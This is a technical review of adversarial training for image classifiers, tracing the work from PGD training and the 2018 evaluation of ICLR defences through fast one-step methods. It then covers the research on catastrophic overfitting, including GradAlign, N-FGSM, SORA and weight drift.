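The FGSM-trained networks resisted FGSM almost perfectly but had no measurable resistance to PGD, while the clean-trained networks had a little. Both FGSM-trained networks were more accurate under FGSM than on clean images, which Mądry and colleagues attribute to label leaking. The random step that revealed the weakness of the 2016 ImageNet model left these networks with at least 90% accuracy, so a tester who relied on it would have wrongly concluded that they were robust.

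Transfer attacks reveal the problem. The FGSM-trained wide network had 95.1% accuracy against FGSM perturbations computed from its own gradients, but 53.7% against those computed on an ordinary wide network. PGD perturbations from a copy trained independently on FGSM examples reduced its accuracy to 0.0%. An attacker who knew only the architecture and training method could therefore have fooled the network on nearly every image. The PGD-trained wide network kept 64.2% accuracy against PGD perturbations from an independently trained copy of itself.

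Widening the PGD-trained network raised its clean accuracy by 7.9 points but its accuracy under 20-step PGD by only 2.1. Widening the FGSM-trained network raised its accuracy on clean images and under FGSM, but its accuracy under PGD stayed at zero, so the extra capacity did not make up for training against a weak attack.

These failures occurred at large values of ε. Mądry and colleagues found that when ε was smaller, the loss was often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD produced similar perturbations, which made FGSM a reasonable attack to train on.

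### The results of 2017

The best MNIST network had 98.8% accuracy on clean images and 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. The best CIFAR-10 network had 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Both results were records in 2017 for such a wide range of attacks, but the developers called the CIFAR-10 figure "still far from satisfactory". The best CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench have since reached about 70%.

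The MNIST network's weights suggest one reason for the gap between the datasets. Its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, and each of the three had a single nonzero weight. Combined with the ReLU, each filter acted as a threshold, outputting zero for any pixel below a certain brightness. If the threshold is 0.5, for instance, raising a black pixel to 0.3 doesn't change the filter's output. Thresholding works for digits that are mostly pure black or white, but a photograph has meaningful shades on both sides of any threshold. When the researchers built such features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

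### The cost of K attack steps

Each attack step takes a forward and a backward pass through the network, and the weight update takes one more of each. Training with K steps therefore takes about K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. That factor is 2 for FGSM training without clean images, 8 for the seven-step CIFAR-10 recipe and 41 for the 40-step MNIST recipe.

*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) lists training times of 780 minutes for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 5,418 minutes, or almost four days, for seven-step PGD training. PGD training therefore took 6.9 times as long, slightly less than the estimate of 8. On ImageNet, one other group had used 53 graphics processors to train against multi-step attacks and another had used 128, more than most researchers could afford.

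### Testing the defences of 2018

Meanwhile, other researchers were proposing defences that took less computation or that they claimed were more accurate. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. The developers of all nine claimed that their defences resisted white-box attacks, but offered no mathematical proof. Athalye and colleagues used only the type of perturbation that each defence's developers had specified, and in most cases they designed an attack around the defence's mechanism. One defence, a method for detecting adversarial examples, missed high-confidence examples made for the undefended classifier, so it needed no specially designed attack. They tested adversarial training with ordinary iterative attacks.

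| Defence | Dataset | Budget | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding of pixels | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| Detection by local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 5% |
| Input transformations, such as compression | ImageNet | ℓ2 | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
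| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | ℓ2 | 55% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (ℓ∞) | 15% |
| PGD adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 47% |

The first seven defences relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that comes from a defence's design rather than from training. They count six of these defences as completely broken and the seventh, Defense-GAN, as partly broken.

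Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The encoding changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. The attackers used the real encoding on the forward pass and a smooth ramp on the backward pass, which gave them an approximate gradient they could use to find adversarial examples. Combined with PGD-style training, the encoding had a claimed accuracy of 80%, but the attack reduced this to 30%, below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

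Randomised defences needed a different approach. Stochastic activation pruning switches off random units at test time, so a gradient computed for one random choice is a poor guide to the next. Its developers had tested it only with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues summed gradients over ten random choices at every step, which reduced accuracy to 0%. They used similar averaging against random resizing and padding, a defence whose developers had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible.

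PixelDefend and Defense-GAN use a generative model to move each input towards typical images before classifying it. The PixelDefend paper claimed 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and described the defence's long chain of calculations as too difficult to differentiate. An attack that approximated the backward pass reduced accuracy to 9%. The attack succeeded only 45% of the time against Defense-GAN, although the researchers who ran it found that adversarial examples would defeat an ideal version of the defence.

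Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims for either PGD training or cascade adversarial training. Cascade training, a method by Na and colleagues, adds stored iterative examples from an earlier network to one-step examples of the current one. At a perturbation budget of 0.015, its accuracy was about 15%, compared with over 70% for PGD training.

They also found none of the usual signs of obfuscated gradients in the PGD-trained model, but the 47% is still only an upper bound on its robust accuracy. They cautioned that adversarial training had proved difficult on ImageNet and that training only on ℓ∞ perturbations gives limited protection under other norms.

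## One-step training with a random start and its sudden collapse, 2019 to 2020

PGD training had survived the attacks of 2018 but was slow, and over the next two years researchers developed faster methods. Shafahi and colleagues took the attack's gradients from the backward passes that training already computes. Wong and colleagues went back to FGSM, started it from a random point, and trained a PGD-resistant CIFAR-10 network in minutes. They also found that a network trained with one-step attacks can stay robust for many epochs (passes through the training data) and then lose all its robustness almost at once.

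### Free adversarial training

PGD training uses only the pixel gradient from each attack step and needs another pass to update the weights. Free adversarial training computes and uses both gradients in every pass. For each batch, the program does the following:

1. It adds the current perturbation δ to the images and runs one forward and one backward pass.
2. It updates the weights with the weight gradient.
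3. It moves each component of δ by ε in the direction given by the sign of the pixel gradient, then clips it to the budget.
4. It repeats these steps on the same batch, m times in all.

The program then moves to the next batch without resetting δ. To offset the repeats, developers divide the number of passes through the data by m. With m = 8, 80 epochs' worth of computation covers the data only ten times, using each batch eight times in a row on each pass. Each weight update uses the perturbation from the previous repeat, and the first update on a new batch uses one computed for different images.

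Shafahi and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 in 785 minutes, five more than ordinary training took and about a seventh of the time PGD training took. The network had an accuracy of 86.0% on clean images and 46.3% under 20-step PGD with ten restarts, close to what PGD training had achieved. The method is still in use, for example to train the robust models in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

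### One FGSM step from a random start

Free training takes FGSM steps of full size, yet its networks resisted PGD, and those from plain FGSM training did not. Wong and colleagues noticed that free training starts each step from a leftover perturbation instead of the original image. They saw little reason why a perturbation made for other images should be a good starting point, and guessed that any nonzero start would do. Their method draws each component of δ₀ uniformly between −ε and ε, then computes

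δ = clip(δ₀ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δ₀, y))), with α = 1.25ε,

and updates the weights on x + δ. For ε = 8/255, the step is 10/255. If a pixel starts 6 brightness levels below its original value and has a positive gradient, it ends 4 levels above. A pixel that starts 1 level above would reach 11, so the program clips it to 8.

The table gives results for one small residual network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The test attack was PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

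| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12.4 |
| FGSM from the previous batch's perturbation | 86.0% | 42.4% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12.1 |
| Free, 8 repeats | 78.4% | 46.2% | 20.9 |
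| PGD, 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues concluded that their method was as effective as PGD training. This is true compared with the 45.8% robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had reported, but that figure was for a different network under a weaker attack. When both methods used the same network and the same fast training techniques, PGD training's robust accuracy was 4.6 percentage points higher, though it took almost six times as long.

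Because one-step training had produced masked gradients before, Wong and colleagues also checked small MNIST networks with integer programming, which computes robust accuracy exactly. At ε = 0.1, robust accuracy was 96.8% after random-start FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training. The networks were too large to check this way at ε = 0.3, the budget used in training. Under a PGD attack at that budget, their accuracies were 88.8% and 89.9%, respectively.

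### How much of the speed comes from the schedule

Wong and colleagues advertised a robust CIFAR-10 network trained in 6 minutes, compared with about 80 hours for the original PGD training. Most of that speedup comes from two techniques they borrowed from DAWNBench, a competition in fast training, rather than from FGSM. The first is a cyclic learning rate, in which the size of the weight updates rises steadily from zero to a maximum and then falls back to zero. This reduces the number of epochs from hundreds to tens. The second is mixed-precision arithmetic, which does many of the calculations with 16-bit numbers.

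The next table shows how long each method took to reach 45% accuracy under PGD. The epochs for free training count every repeat.

| Method | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 7 steps, original code | 205 | 1,456 | 4,966 |
| Free, original code | 205 | 198 | 674 |
| PGD, 7 steps, fast techniques | 10 | 105 | 17.5 |
| Free, fast techniques | 80 | 13 | 17.4 |
| FGSM from a random start, fast techniques | 15 | 25 | 6.3 |

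The new setup made PGD training 284 times faster, partly because the original code trained a different network. Replacing PGD with FGSM then made training another 2.8 times faster. An epoch of FGSM training takes twice as long as an epoch of free training, because it needs separate backward passes for the perturbation and the weights, but FGSM training needs far fewer epochs.

On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues trained with FGSM for 15 epochs on one machine with four graphics processors, using small images first and larger ones later. This took 12 hours, compared with 52 for free training. Accuracy under PGD was 43.3% for free training and 43.4% for FGSM training at ε = 2/255, and 31.1% and 30.2% at 4/255. Clean accuracy was lower with FGSM training, by 3.5 points at 2/255 and 5.0 points at 4/255. Free training did not benefit from the same schedule. With as much computation as the FGSM run,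 it reached at most 28% accuracy under PGD at 4/255.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The two rows with 0.0% accuracy in the first table are cases of what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. During one-step training, a network that has become fairly robust suddenly loses its resistance to multi-step attacks, while its accuracy under the training attack rises.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed one such run of plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, test accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. A developer who watched only the training loss would have mistaken the collapse for a sudden improvement. Before the collapse, the average PGD loss was never more than 5% above the FGSM loss, so for most of the training one gradient step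 came close to the worst perturbation, and the network was not yet masking its gradients.

"Overfitting" here means that the model overfits to the attack used in training. Its accuracy under PGD falls to zero on the training images as well as on new ones. In robust overfitting, by contrast, accuracy under attack gradually declines on test images while it still rises on training images. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw a slight decline of that kind even in long runs without a collapse, so the two problems need separate remedies.

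The drop is so large that it is easy to detect. At the end of each epoch, Wong and colleagues ran five-step PGD on a single batch of training images. If accuracy suddenly fell, they stopped training and kept a network from before the collapse. The kept networks reached 38.9% accuracy under PGD for plain FGSM training and 40.4% for training with a random start and a step of 16/255. Clean accuracy was only about 71% for both, about 15 points lower than in the full runs, probably because training ended before the learning rate had fallen.

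Success also depends on training details. In the random-start experiments, robustness improved as the step grew to 10/255, but steps above 11/255 led to collapse. Wong and colleagues add that the learning-rate schedule and the number of epochs can make a collapse more likely. *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* (2020) also finds the method sensitive to step size, as well as to network architecture. *SORA* (2026) still uses plain FGSM training as a baseline for judging whether other methods avoid the collapse.

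### Why the randomised attack of 2017 had failed in training

Tramèr and colleagues had trained an MNIST network on their randomised attack, which splits the budget between a random move of fixed size and the gradient step, and the network had kept only 18.0% accuracy under PGD. Wong and colleagues repeated the experiment on MNIST at ε = 0.3, with ten runs for each combination of start and step:

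| Random start | Gradient step | Average accuracy under PGD | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.15 or −0.15 per pixel (as in 2017) | 0.15 | 34.6% | 36.1 |
| +0.15 or −0.15 per pixel | 0.30 | 26.5% | 32.5 |
| Uniform between −0.3 and +0.3 | 0.15 | 72.9% | 10.4 |
| Uniform between −0.3 and +0.3 | 0.30 | 86.2% | 0.8 |

The uniform start made the largest difference, and the longer step helped only when combined with it. With the 2017 recipe, the standard deviation was larger than the average, which suggests that some runs ended robust and others collapsed. Given that variation, a single network with 18.0% is unsurprising. The dataset cannot be the reason for the old failure, because the new method also worked on MNIST. Training length may have contributed. Tramèr and colleagues trained for 100 epochs and mention no check for a collapse, but the comparison above does not vary the number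 of epochs.

Wong and colleagues thought that the older methods failed because their perturbations lacked variety. Plain FGSM changes every pixel by +ε or −ε, and the 2017 attack changes it by +ε, −ε or nothing, so the network never trains on values in between. When they ran PGD on a collapsed network, the harmful perturbations contained more of these intermediate changes than those found on a robust network. But the second row of the table fits this explanation poorly. A step of 0.30 from +0.15 or −0.15 ends, after clipping, at a change of 0.15 or 0.30, so training included intermediate values and still went badly.

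Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the idea by training on PGD perturbations after pushing every pixel's change out to +ε or −ε. Accuracy under PGD was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training. A network can therefore become robust without training on any intermediate changes, as long as the signs come from an iterative attack.

### How a random start shortens the perturbation

They proposed instead that the random start helps by making the perturbation smaller. Consider a pixel with a positive gradient. It starts at η, which is equally likely to be anywhere between −ε and ε, and moves to η + α, or to ε if that is lower. For steps of up to 2ε, its average squared change is

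(1/2ε) · [∫ x² dx, from α − ε to ε, + αε²] = ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε).

The integral covers starts from which the pixel stays within the budget, and αε² covers those from which clipping stops it at ε. A negative gradient gives the same result. Adding up all d pixels and taking the square root gives the bound

average ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · √(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)).

This is an upper bound because an average length cannot exceed the square root of the average squared length. With thousands of pixels, the two are almost equal. A plain FGSM perturbation has length ε√d, so the bound translates into an equivalent FGSM step:

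| Step after the random start | Bound as a share of ε√d | Equivalent plain FGSM step for ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (noise only) | 0.577 | 4.6/255 |
| ε | 0.816 | 6.5/255 |
| 1.25ε | 0.888 | 7.1/255 |
| 2ε | 1 | 8/255 |

At the recommended step of 1.25ε, five in eight pixels end at the edge of the budget, and the rest end between 0.25ε and ε. At 2ε, the step of 16/255 that made training collapse, every pixel reaches the edge, so the random start no longer shortens the perturbation.

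The proof assumes that a pixel's start is independent of the sign of its gradient, but it need not be, because the gradient depends on the start. If every gradient pointed away from the original image, a step of ε would carry every pixel to the edge, and the perturbation would be as long as in plain FGSM. In an image with thousands of values, one pixel's start probably has little influence on its own gradient, so the formula should be a good approximation. Whether or not the assumption holds, clipping ensures that the random start never makes the perturbation longer than in plain FGSM.

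A shorter perturbation matters because FGSM relies on a linear estimate of the loss. For a smooth loss, the main error in that estimate is ½δᵀHδ, where H contains the second derivatives. This error grows with the square of the perturbation's length. At a step size of 1.25ε, the squared length is 79% of the plain FGSM value, so the error should fall by about a fifth. If the loss were linear, the perturbation would still raise it 86% as much as plain FGSM does. ReLU networks are not smooth, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the error on CIFAR-10 images. They set part of each perturbation to zero, which shortens it without changing its ℓ∞ norm, and found that the linear estimate became more accurate.

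If the length of the perturbation is what matters, plain FGSM with a smaller step should work as well as a random start. They trained with a step of 7/255 and no random start, using early stopping for every method. Accuracy under PGD at ε = 8/255 was 45.4%, compared with 45.6% for the random start and 36.4% for plain FGSM with the full step. The drawback of the smaller step is that the network trains only on perturbations within a smaller budget than the one it has to withstand.

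However, the random start seems to give some protection beyond shortening the perturbation. Without early stopping, plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 worked up to ε = 6/255, and random-start training worked up to 9/255. By the formula, a random-start perturbation at 9/255 is about as long as a plain one at 8/255, where plain training collapsed.

That protection fails at slightly larger values of ε. At ε = 10/255, random-start training finished with 0% accuracy under PGD. At 16/255, early stopping raised its accuracy to 22.24%, compared with 30.65% for ten-step PGD training with early stopping. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, random-start training already failed at 8/255.

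### The collapse in a network with four filters

FGSM finds the worst perturbation if the input gradient is the same everywhere within the budget. To measure how close the gradient is to constant, Andriushchenko and Flammarion compute the cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. They average this over images and call the result gradient alignment. It is 1 for a linear loss and close to 0 if the gradients are unrelated. In the CIFAR-10 run that collapsed around epoch 23, gradient alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

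A network with one convolutional layer of four 3 × 3 filters, trained with FGSM at ε = 10/255, also collapsed, around epoch 6, so the collapse requires neither depth nor a large number of weights. One filter had turned into a Laplace filter, an edge detector that responds to the difference between a pixel and its neighbours and strongly amplifies fine noise. Its weights kept growing after the collapse. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

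FGSM fails here because of how the filter interacts with the ReLU that follows it. On an unmodified image, the filter's output is negative at most positions, so the ReLU outputs zero there and those positions contribute nothing to the gradient. A little random noise makes nearly half of the outputs positive, and the gradient then comes largely from different parts of the image. Suppose 4 of 100 equally weighted positions are active on the clean image and 50 on the noisy one, with 2 in common. The cosine similarity between the two gradients is then 2/√(4 × 50), or 0.14. FGSM uses the gradient from the 4 positions, which predicts the loss poorly farther from the clean image.

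Gradient alignment is higher at the start of training. For a one-layer network with random initial weights, Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that it is at least 0.5 in the limit of many filters and image patches. Their deeper network, a ResNet-18, started at 0.85. This helps explain why FGSM training succeeds at first. In the ResNet-18, though, they could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse.

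### GradAlign

They therefore added a penalty to the FGSM training loss that discourages low gradient alignment in the network as a whole:

λ · [1 − cos(∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y))],

where η is a random perturbation within the budget and λ sets the strength of the penalty. GradAlign, as they call it, depends only on the directions of the two gradients. The loss can be steep as long as its direction of steepest rise stays the same.

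The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without early stopping, averaged over five runs. The test attack was again PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

| Training | Clean, ε = 8/255 | PGD, ε = 8/255 | Clean, ε = 16/255 | PGD, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.2% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 0.0% |
| FGSM from a random start | 84.3% | 45.1% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
| Free, 8 repeats | 77.9% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 0.0% |
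| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.0% | 47.6% | 58.5% | 28.9% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 82.2% | 48.4% | 68.7% | 9.9% |
| PGD, 2 steps, with GradAlign | 81.2% | 47.8% | 61.4% | 29.8% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 81.9% | 50.0% | 60.3% | 33.2% |

Free training also collapsed at the larger budget, as did some two-step PGD runs, so the problem is not limited to FGSM. With GradAlign, training did not collapse even at 32/255, although clean accuracy there was only 23%. The researchers chose λ by its results on the test set, which may slightly overstate the method's performance. At 16/255, any λ from 0.25 to 4 gave close to the best result, while some runs collapsed with smaller values.

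GradAlign's penalty is slow to compute because it contains input gradients, which already come from a backward pass. Finding the penalty's gradient with respect to the weights requires backpropagating through that pass as well. This double backpropagation made training take about three times as long as with FGSM alone, or roughly six times as long as ordinary training. Two-step PGD training needs about three times as much computation as ordinary training, and at 8/255 it was slightly more robust than GradAlign. GradAlign is therefore worth the extra computation mainly at perturbation budgets where the faster methods collapse.

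GradAlign's results at large budgets also depend heavily on the test. AutoAttack is a fixed set of strong attacks that has become the standard test of robust accuracy. Under it, the GradAlign network's accuracy fell from 47.6% to 44.5% at 8/255, but from 28.9% to 20.6% at 16/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion regard both drops as normal for adversarially trained networks. But the second is much larger, and they give no AutoAttack result for PGD training at that budget, so it is hard to say how much of the gap to PGD training GradAlign closes.

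Their ImageNet results also cast doubt on the random start. Plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, the budgets that Wong and colleagues had used. Its accuracy under PGD was 42.1% at 2/255 and 30.6% at 4/255, compared with 41.1% and 27.8% with a random start. At 6/255, plain FGSM training ended at 20.6%, while random-start training collapsed after about three epochs and ended at 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, training with a random start had collapsed only at larger budgets than plain FGSM training. The ImageNet runs were not repeated because that would have taken too much computation, so these figures may partly reflect chance.

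## Causes and cures of catastrophic overfitting, 2021 to 2026

GradAlign kept one-step training from collapsing, but its penalty tripled the training time. Researchers have since looked for faster cures and tried to explain why a network that has been robust for many epochs loses its robustness within one. Their explanations start from measurements of different things, such as the shape of the loss, the perturbed images, the features a network uses, and the path of its weights.

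### Distorted loss along the attack direction

Plain FGSM moves every pixel by the full ε, so the network trains only on full-size perturbations. Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, traced the collapse to the smaller perturbations that this training skips. A collapsed network correctly classifies images with the full perturbation, but smaller perturbations in the same direction fool it.

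On a robust network, accuracy should fall steadily as the forward FGSM step grows. *SORA* found a different pattern in a collapsed network trained with a budget of 8/255. Accuracy dropped sharply for a forward step of 2/255 but was high at 6/255. Steps of the same lengths taken backwards, against the gradient, had the opposite results. *SORA* calls this pattern epsilon overfitting, because the network has fitted particular perturbation sizes instead of the whole budget.

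Kim and colleagues try several step lengths along the FGSM direction and train on the shortest one that causes a misclassification. The resulting networks are not very robust, however. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) measured 52.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-10 but only 38.3% under AutoAttack. This 14-point gap, compared with under 5 points for PGD training with averaged weights, suggests that ten gradient steps still miss many harmful perturbations.

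### Stronger noise without clipping

N-FGSM, from *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022), modifies random-start FGSM. It draws the starting noise from a wider range than the budget, usually from −2ε to 2ε, and does not clip the final perturbation. With a step of ε, a pixel with a positive gradient then ends up between −ε and 3ε from its original value. Half of the pixels end outside the budget, and a quarter end up shifted in the direction opposite to their gradient.

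If the noise is independent of the gradient's sign, the average squared change is 4ε²/3 + ε², or 7ε²/3, so the perturbation is about 1.5 times as long as plain FGSM's. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had credited the random start with making perturbations shorter. N-FGSM resists collapse better even though its perturbations are longer, so length cannot be the whole explanation. Epsilon overfitting suggests that the noise also helps by leaving the network no fixed perturbation size to fit.

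N-FGSM needs no more passes through the network than random-start FGSM. On CIFAR-10 with a wide residual network, *SORA* reports AutoAttack accuracy of 0.0% for random-start FGSM, 45.3% for N-FGSM and 47.2% for ten-step PGD training. But N-FGSM failed on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, where a smaller residual network trained with it had 1.9% accuracy, compared with 50.7% after ten-step PGD training.

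### Training examples whose loss falls under attack

An attack is meant to raise the loss, but on some training images a one-step attack lowers it. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, calls the resulting images abnormal adversarial examples. Lin describes a feedback loop in which training on these examples further bends the network's already distorted decision boundary, and the next attack then produces more of them. This would explain why catastrophic overfitting happens so fast. Lin adds a penalty that suppresses abnormal examples, which can prevent catastrophic overfitting.

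The timing suggests that abnormal examples speed up the collapse rather than start it. *SORA* tracked several possible warning signs through an FGSM run, and the share of abnormal examples changed only after FGSM and PGD accuracy had diverged. The penalty also adds little when training is already stable. On TissueMNIST, another medical dataset, the paper reports the same results for N-FGSM and Lin's method with one residual network, to two decimal places, on clean images and under three attacks. Identical results would be expected if the penalty never took effect.

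### Matching the step to the curvature

The method that gives *SORA* its name estimates where the loss peaks along the FGSM direction and tries not to step past that point. Write g for the input gradient at the randomly perturbed starting point, p for its sign, and g′ for the gradient after the step. The ratio

v = p·g′ / ‖g‖₁

is 1 if the gradient has not changed, as for a linear loss, and smaller if the loss flattens along the way. For a quadratic loss, the peak lies at the length of the step just taken, divided by 1 − v. The method puts a constant α₀ in place of that length and adds an upper limit:

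α* = min(α_max, α₀/(1 − v)), with α₀ = 0.02 and α_max = 2ε.

If v is 1 or more, the method uses α_max. At ε = 8/255, a ratio of 0.5 gives a step of 0.04, about 10/255, and a ratio of zero gives about 5/255. For ratios above roughly 0.68, the step stays at the limit of 16/255. Each pixel then moves by a random amount between zero and α*, and the program does not clip the result to the budget.

The estimate takes almost no extra computation. Training already computes g for the perturbation, and continuing the weight update's backward pass to the pixels gives g′. The program averages v over past batches and uses the average for the next batch, so the step depends on slightly older weights and different images. The cosine of the angle between the two gradients can also be an early sign of catastrophic overfitting. In one FGSM run, it began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM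 and PGD accuracy visibly diverged.

On CIFAR-10, the method nearly always used the largest allowed step, so its adaptive rule had little effect. Its AutoAttack accuracy was 43.8%, compared with 44.0% for N-FGSM and 46.2% for ten-step PGD training. On PathMNIST, the step kept changing, and accuracy was 35.5%, compared with 1.9% for N-FGSM. Two-step PGD training reached a higher 40.8% there but needed one more forward and backward pass per batch.

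On PathMNIST, the full method reached 45.6% PGD-10 accuracy. Accuracy fell to 17.2% without the adaptive length and to 34.1% with clipping, but barely changed, at 45.4%, without the random choice of step for each pixel. The last result counts somewhat against the epsilon-overfitting account, which blames the collapse partly on a lack of variety in the perturbations, although the random start still supplied some variety.

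### Planted features and hidden triggers

A bent loss surface describes the failure but doesn't explain why training would bend the surface. One possibility is that the network gains something from the bending. In *Catastrophic Overfitting Can Be Induced with Discriminative Non-Robust Features*, Ortiz-Jiménez, de Jorge and colleagues (2023) tested this by adding features to the images. These features help a network tell the classes apart but are not enough for robust classification. One-step training then collapsed at much smaller perturbation budgets than usual. The researchers concluded that the network uses easy features as a shortcut, which leads to the collapse.

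Lin also blames shortcuts, which let a network resist the training attack without becoming robust, and disrupts them by perturbing the weights during training. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the shortcut to a backdoor. An attacker creates a backdoor by planting a small pattern, the trigger, in some of the training images. The trained network then assigns any image with the trigger to a class the attacker chose, but classifies other images normally. Similarly, a collapsed network classifies FGSM examples very accurately and still recognises clean images, but fails under other attacks. Zhao and colleagues propose that FGSM perturbations have become weak triggers for the correct class, and that the network processes these triggers along a separate pathway.

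Zhao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and compared the perturbation signs of different classes. At epoch 5, while training was stable, the classes had distinct patterns. At epoch 20, after the collapse, the patterns overlapped completely. They take this as evidence that the separate pathway now dominates the gradient. But complete overlap is odd if the triggers are supposed to identify a class. The experiment by He and colleagues, in which collapsed networks recovered random labels from perturbations, is more direct evidence that perturbations carry label information.

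Zhao and colleagues also modified training by keeping a running average of the perturbation signs for each class and adding a loss term that favors perturbations that differ from it. Random-start FGSM training ended with 0% accuracy under PGD without the term and 34.0% under ten-step PGD (PGD-10) with it. Accuracy with the term fell to 21.0% under 50-step PGD and 14.8% under AutoAttack, which means much of the apparent gain came from the weakness of the ten-step attack.

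The comparison with backdoors also suggests repairs, such as fine-tuning a collapsed network on clean images, but this helped only briefly before the collapse tended to return. Zhao and colleagues therefore also propose penalizing weights that lie far from their layer's average, to keep the separate pathway from forming.

### Features shared between classes

In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) study features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. To measure how much a network relies on shared features, they record how much each feature adds to the score of the correct class, average this over the adversarial examples of each class, and compare the averages between classes. In a 200-epoch PGD training run on CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 108. Reliance on shared features was higher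 at epoch 108 than at epoch 70, but had fallen substantially by the end of the run.

One explanation for the decline in robustness starts from the training labels. A wheel raises the scores for both car and truck, which helps rule out the other eight classes. But ordinary labels assign all the probability to one class, so the score for the wrong class keeps the loss from falling further. Late in training, the network therefore drops shared features in favour of class-specific ones. Softer labels, which leave some probability for similar classes, preserve the shared features and reduce the decline.

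This hypothesis explains robust overfitting, the slow loss of test robustness. Wei and colleagues extend their analysis to one-step training, but a shift over about 90 epochs does not fit well with a collapse that takes less than one epoch.

### Weight drift

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, a preprint with a single author, looks at the weights instead of the images. Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255 and saved two sets of weights every 100 batches, or about a quarter of an epoch. One set was the current weights w. The other was their running average w̄, which the program updates after every batch:

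w̄ ← 0.9995 w̄ + 0.0005 w.

The last 100 batches make up only about 5% of this average. The collapse happened between two consecutive checkpoints:

| Measure | Current weights, last checkpoint before | Current weights, 100 batches later | Running average, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% | 44–46% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% | – |
| Cosine between training attack and PGD | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.75–0.83 |

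After the collapse, the network is in effect training on harmless noise, which explains why clean accuracy rises. With more frequent checkpoints, Pan saw the cosine fall from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before PGD-10 accuracy dropped. Accuracy under a weaker attack, with three steps of 2/255, rose to 86% and so did not reveal the collapse. Images whose correct class had led by the smallest margin tended to fail first, and the order was similar in a second run.

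Pan then asked whether the training loss gives the weights any reason to return. The test follows a straight line from the running average to the current weights,

w(α) = w̄ + α(w − w̄), with α from 0 to 1,

and measures the training loss and PGD-10 accuracy along it, with new FGSM perturbations at every point. Pan did this for twelve pairs of checkpoints, half of them from after the collapse. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level on every line. On the six later lines, PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value, with the steepest part of the fall beginning at an α of 0.6 to 0.8.

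Pan concludes from this that the weights drift in directions that barely affect the training loss, so training does almost nothing to bring them back. This fits the degenerate minimum that Tramèr and colleagues described. The new finding is that a robust network and one with masked gradients can be close together in weight space, with no barrier of high loss between them.

The 7.5% may matter more than it seems. Pan's training protocol uses label smoothing, with a target probability of about 64% for the correct class and the rest divided among the others. With ten classes, the smoothed loss ranges from a minimum of about 1.44 to 2.30 when the model gives every class equal probability. If the measured loss includes the smoothing, 7.5% of a loss of 1.8 is about a sixth of that range, which could be enough to influence the weights.

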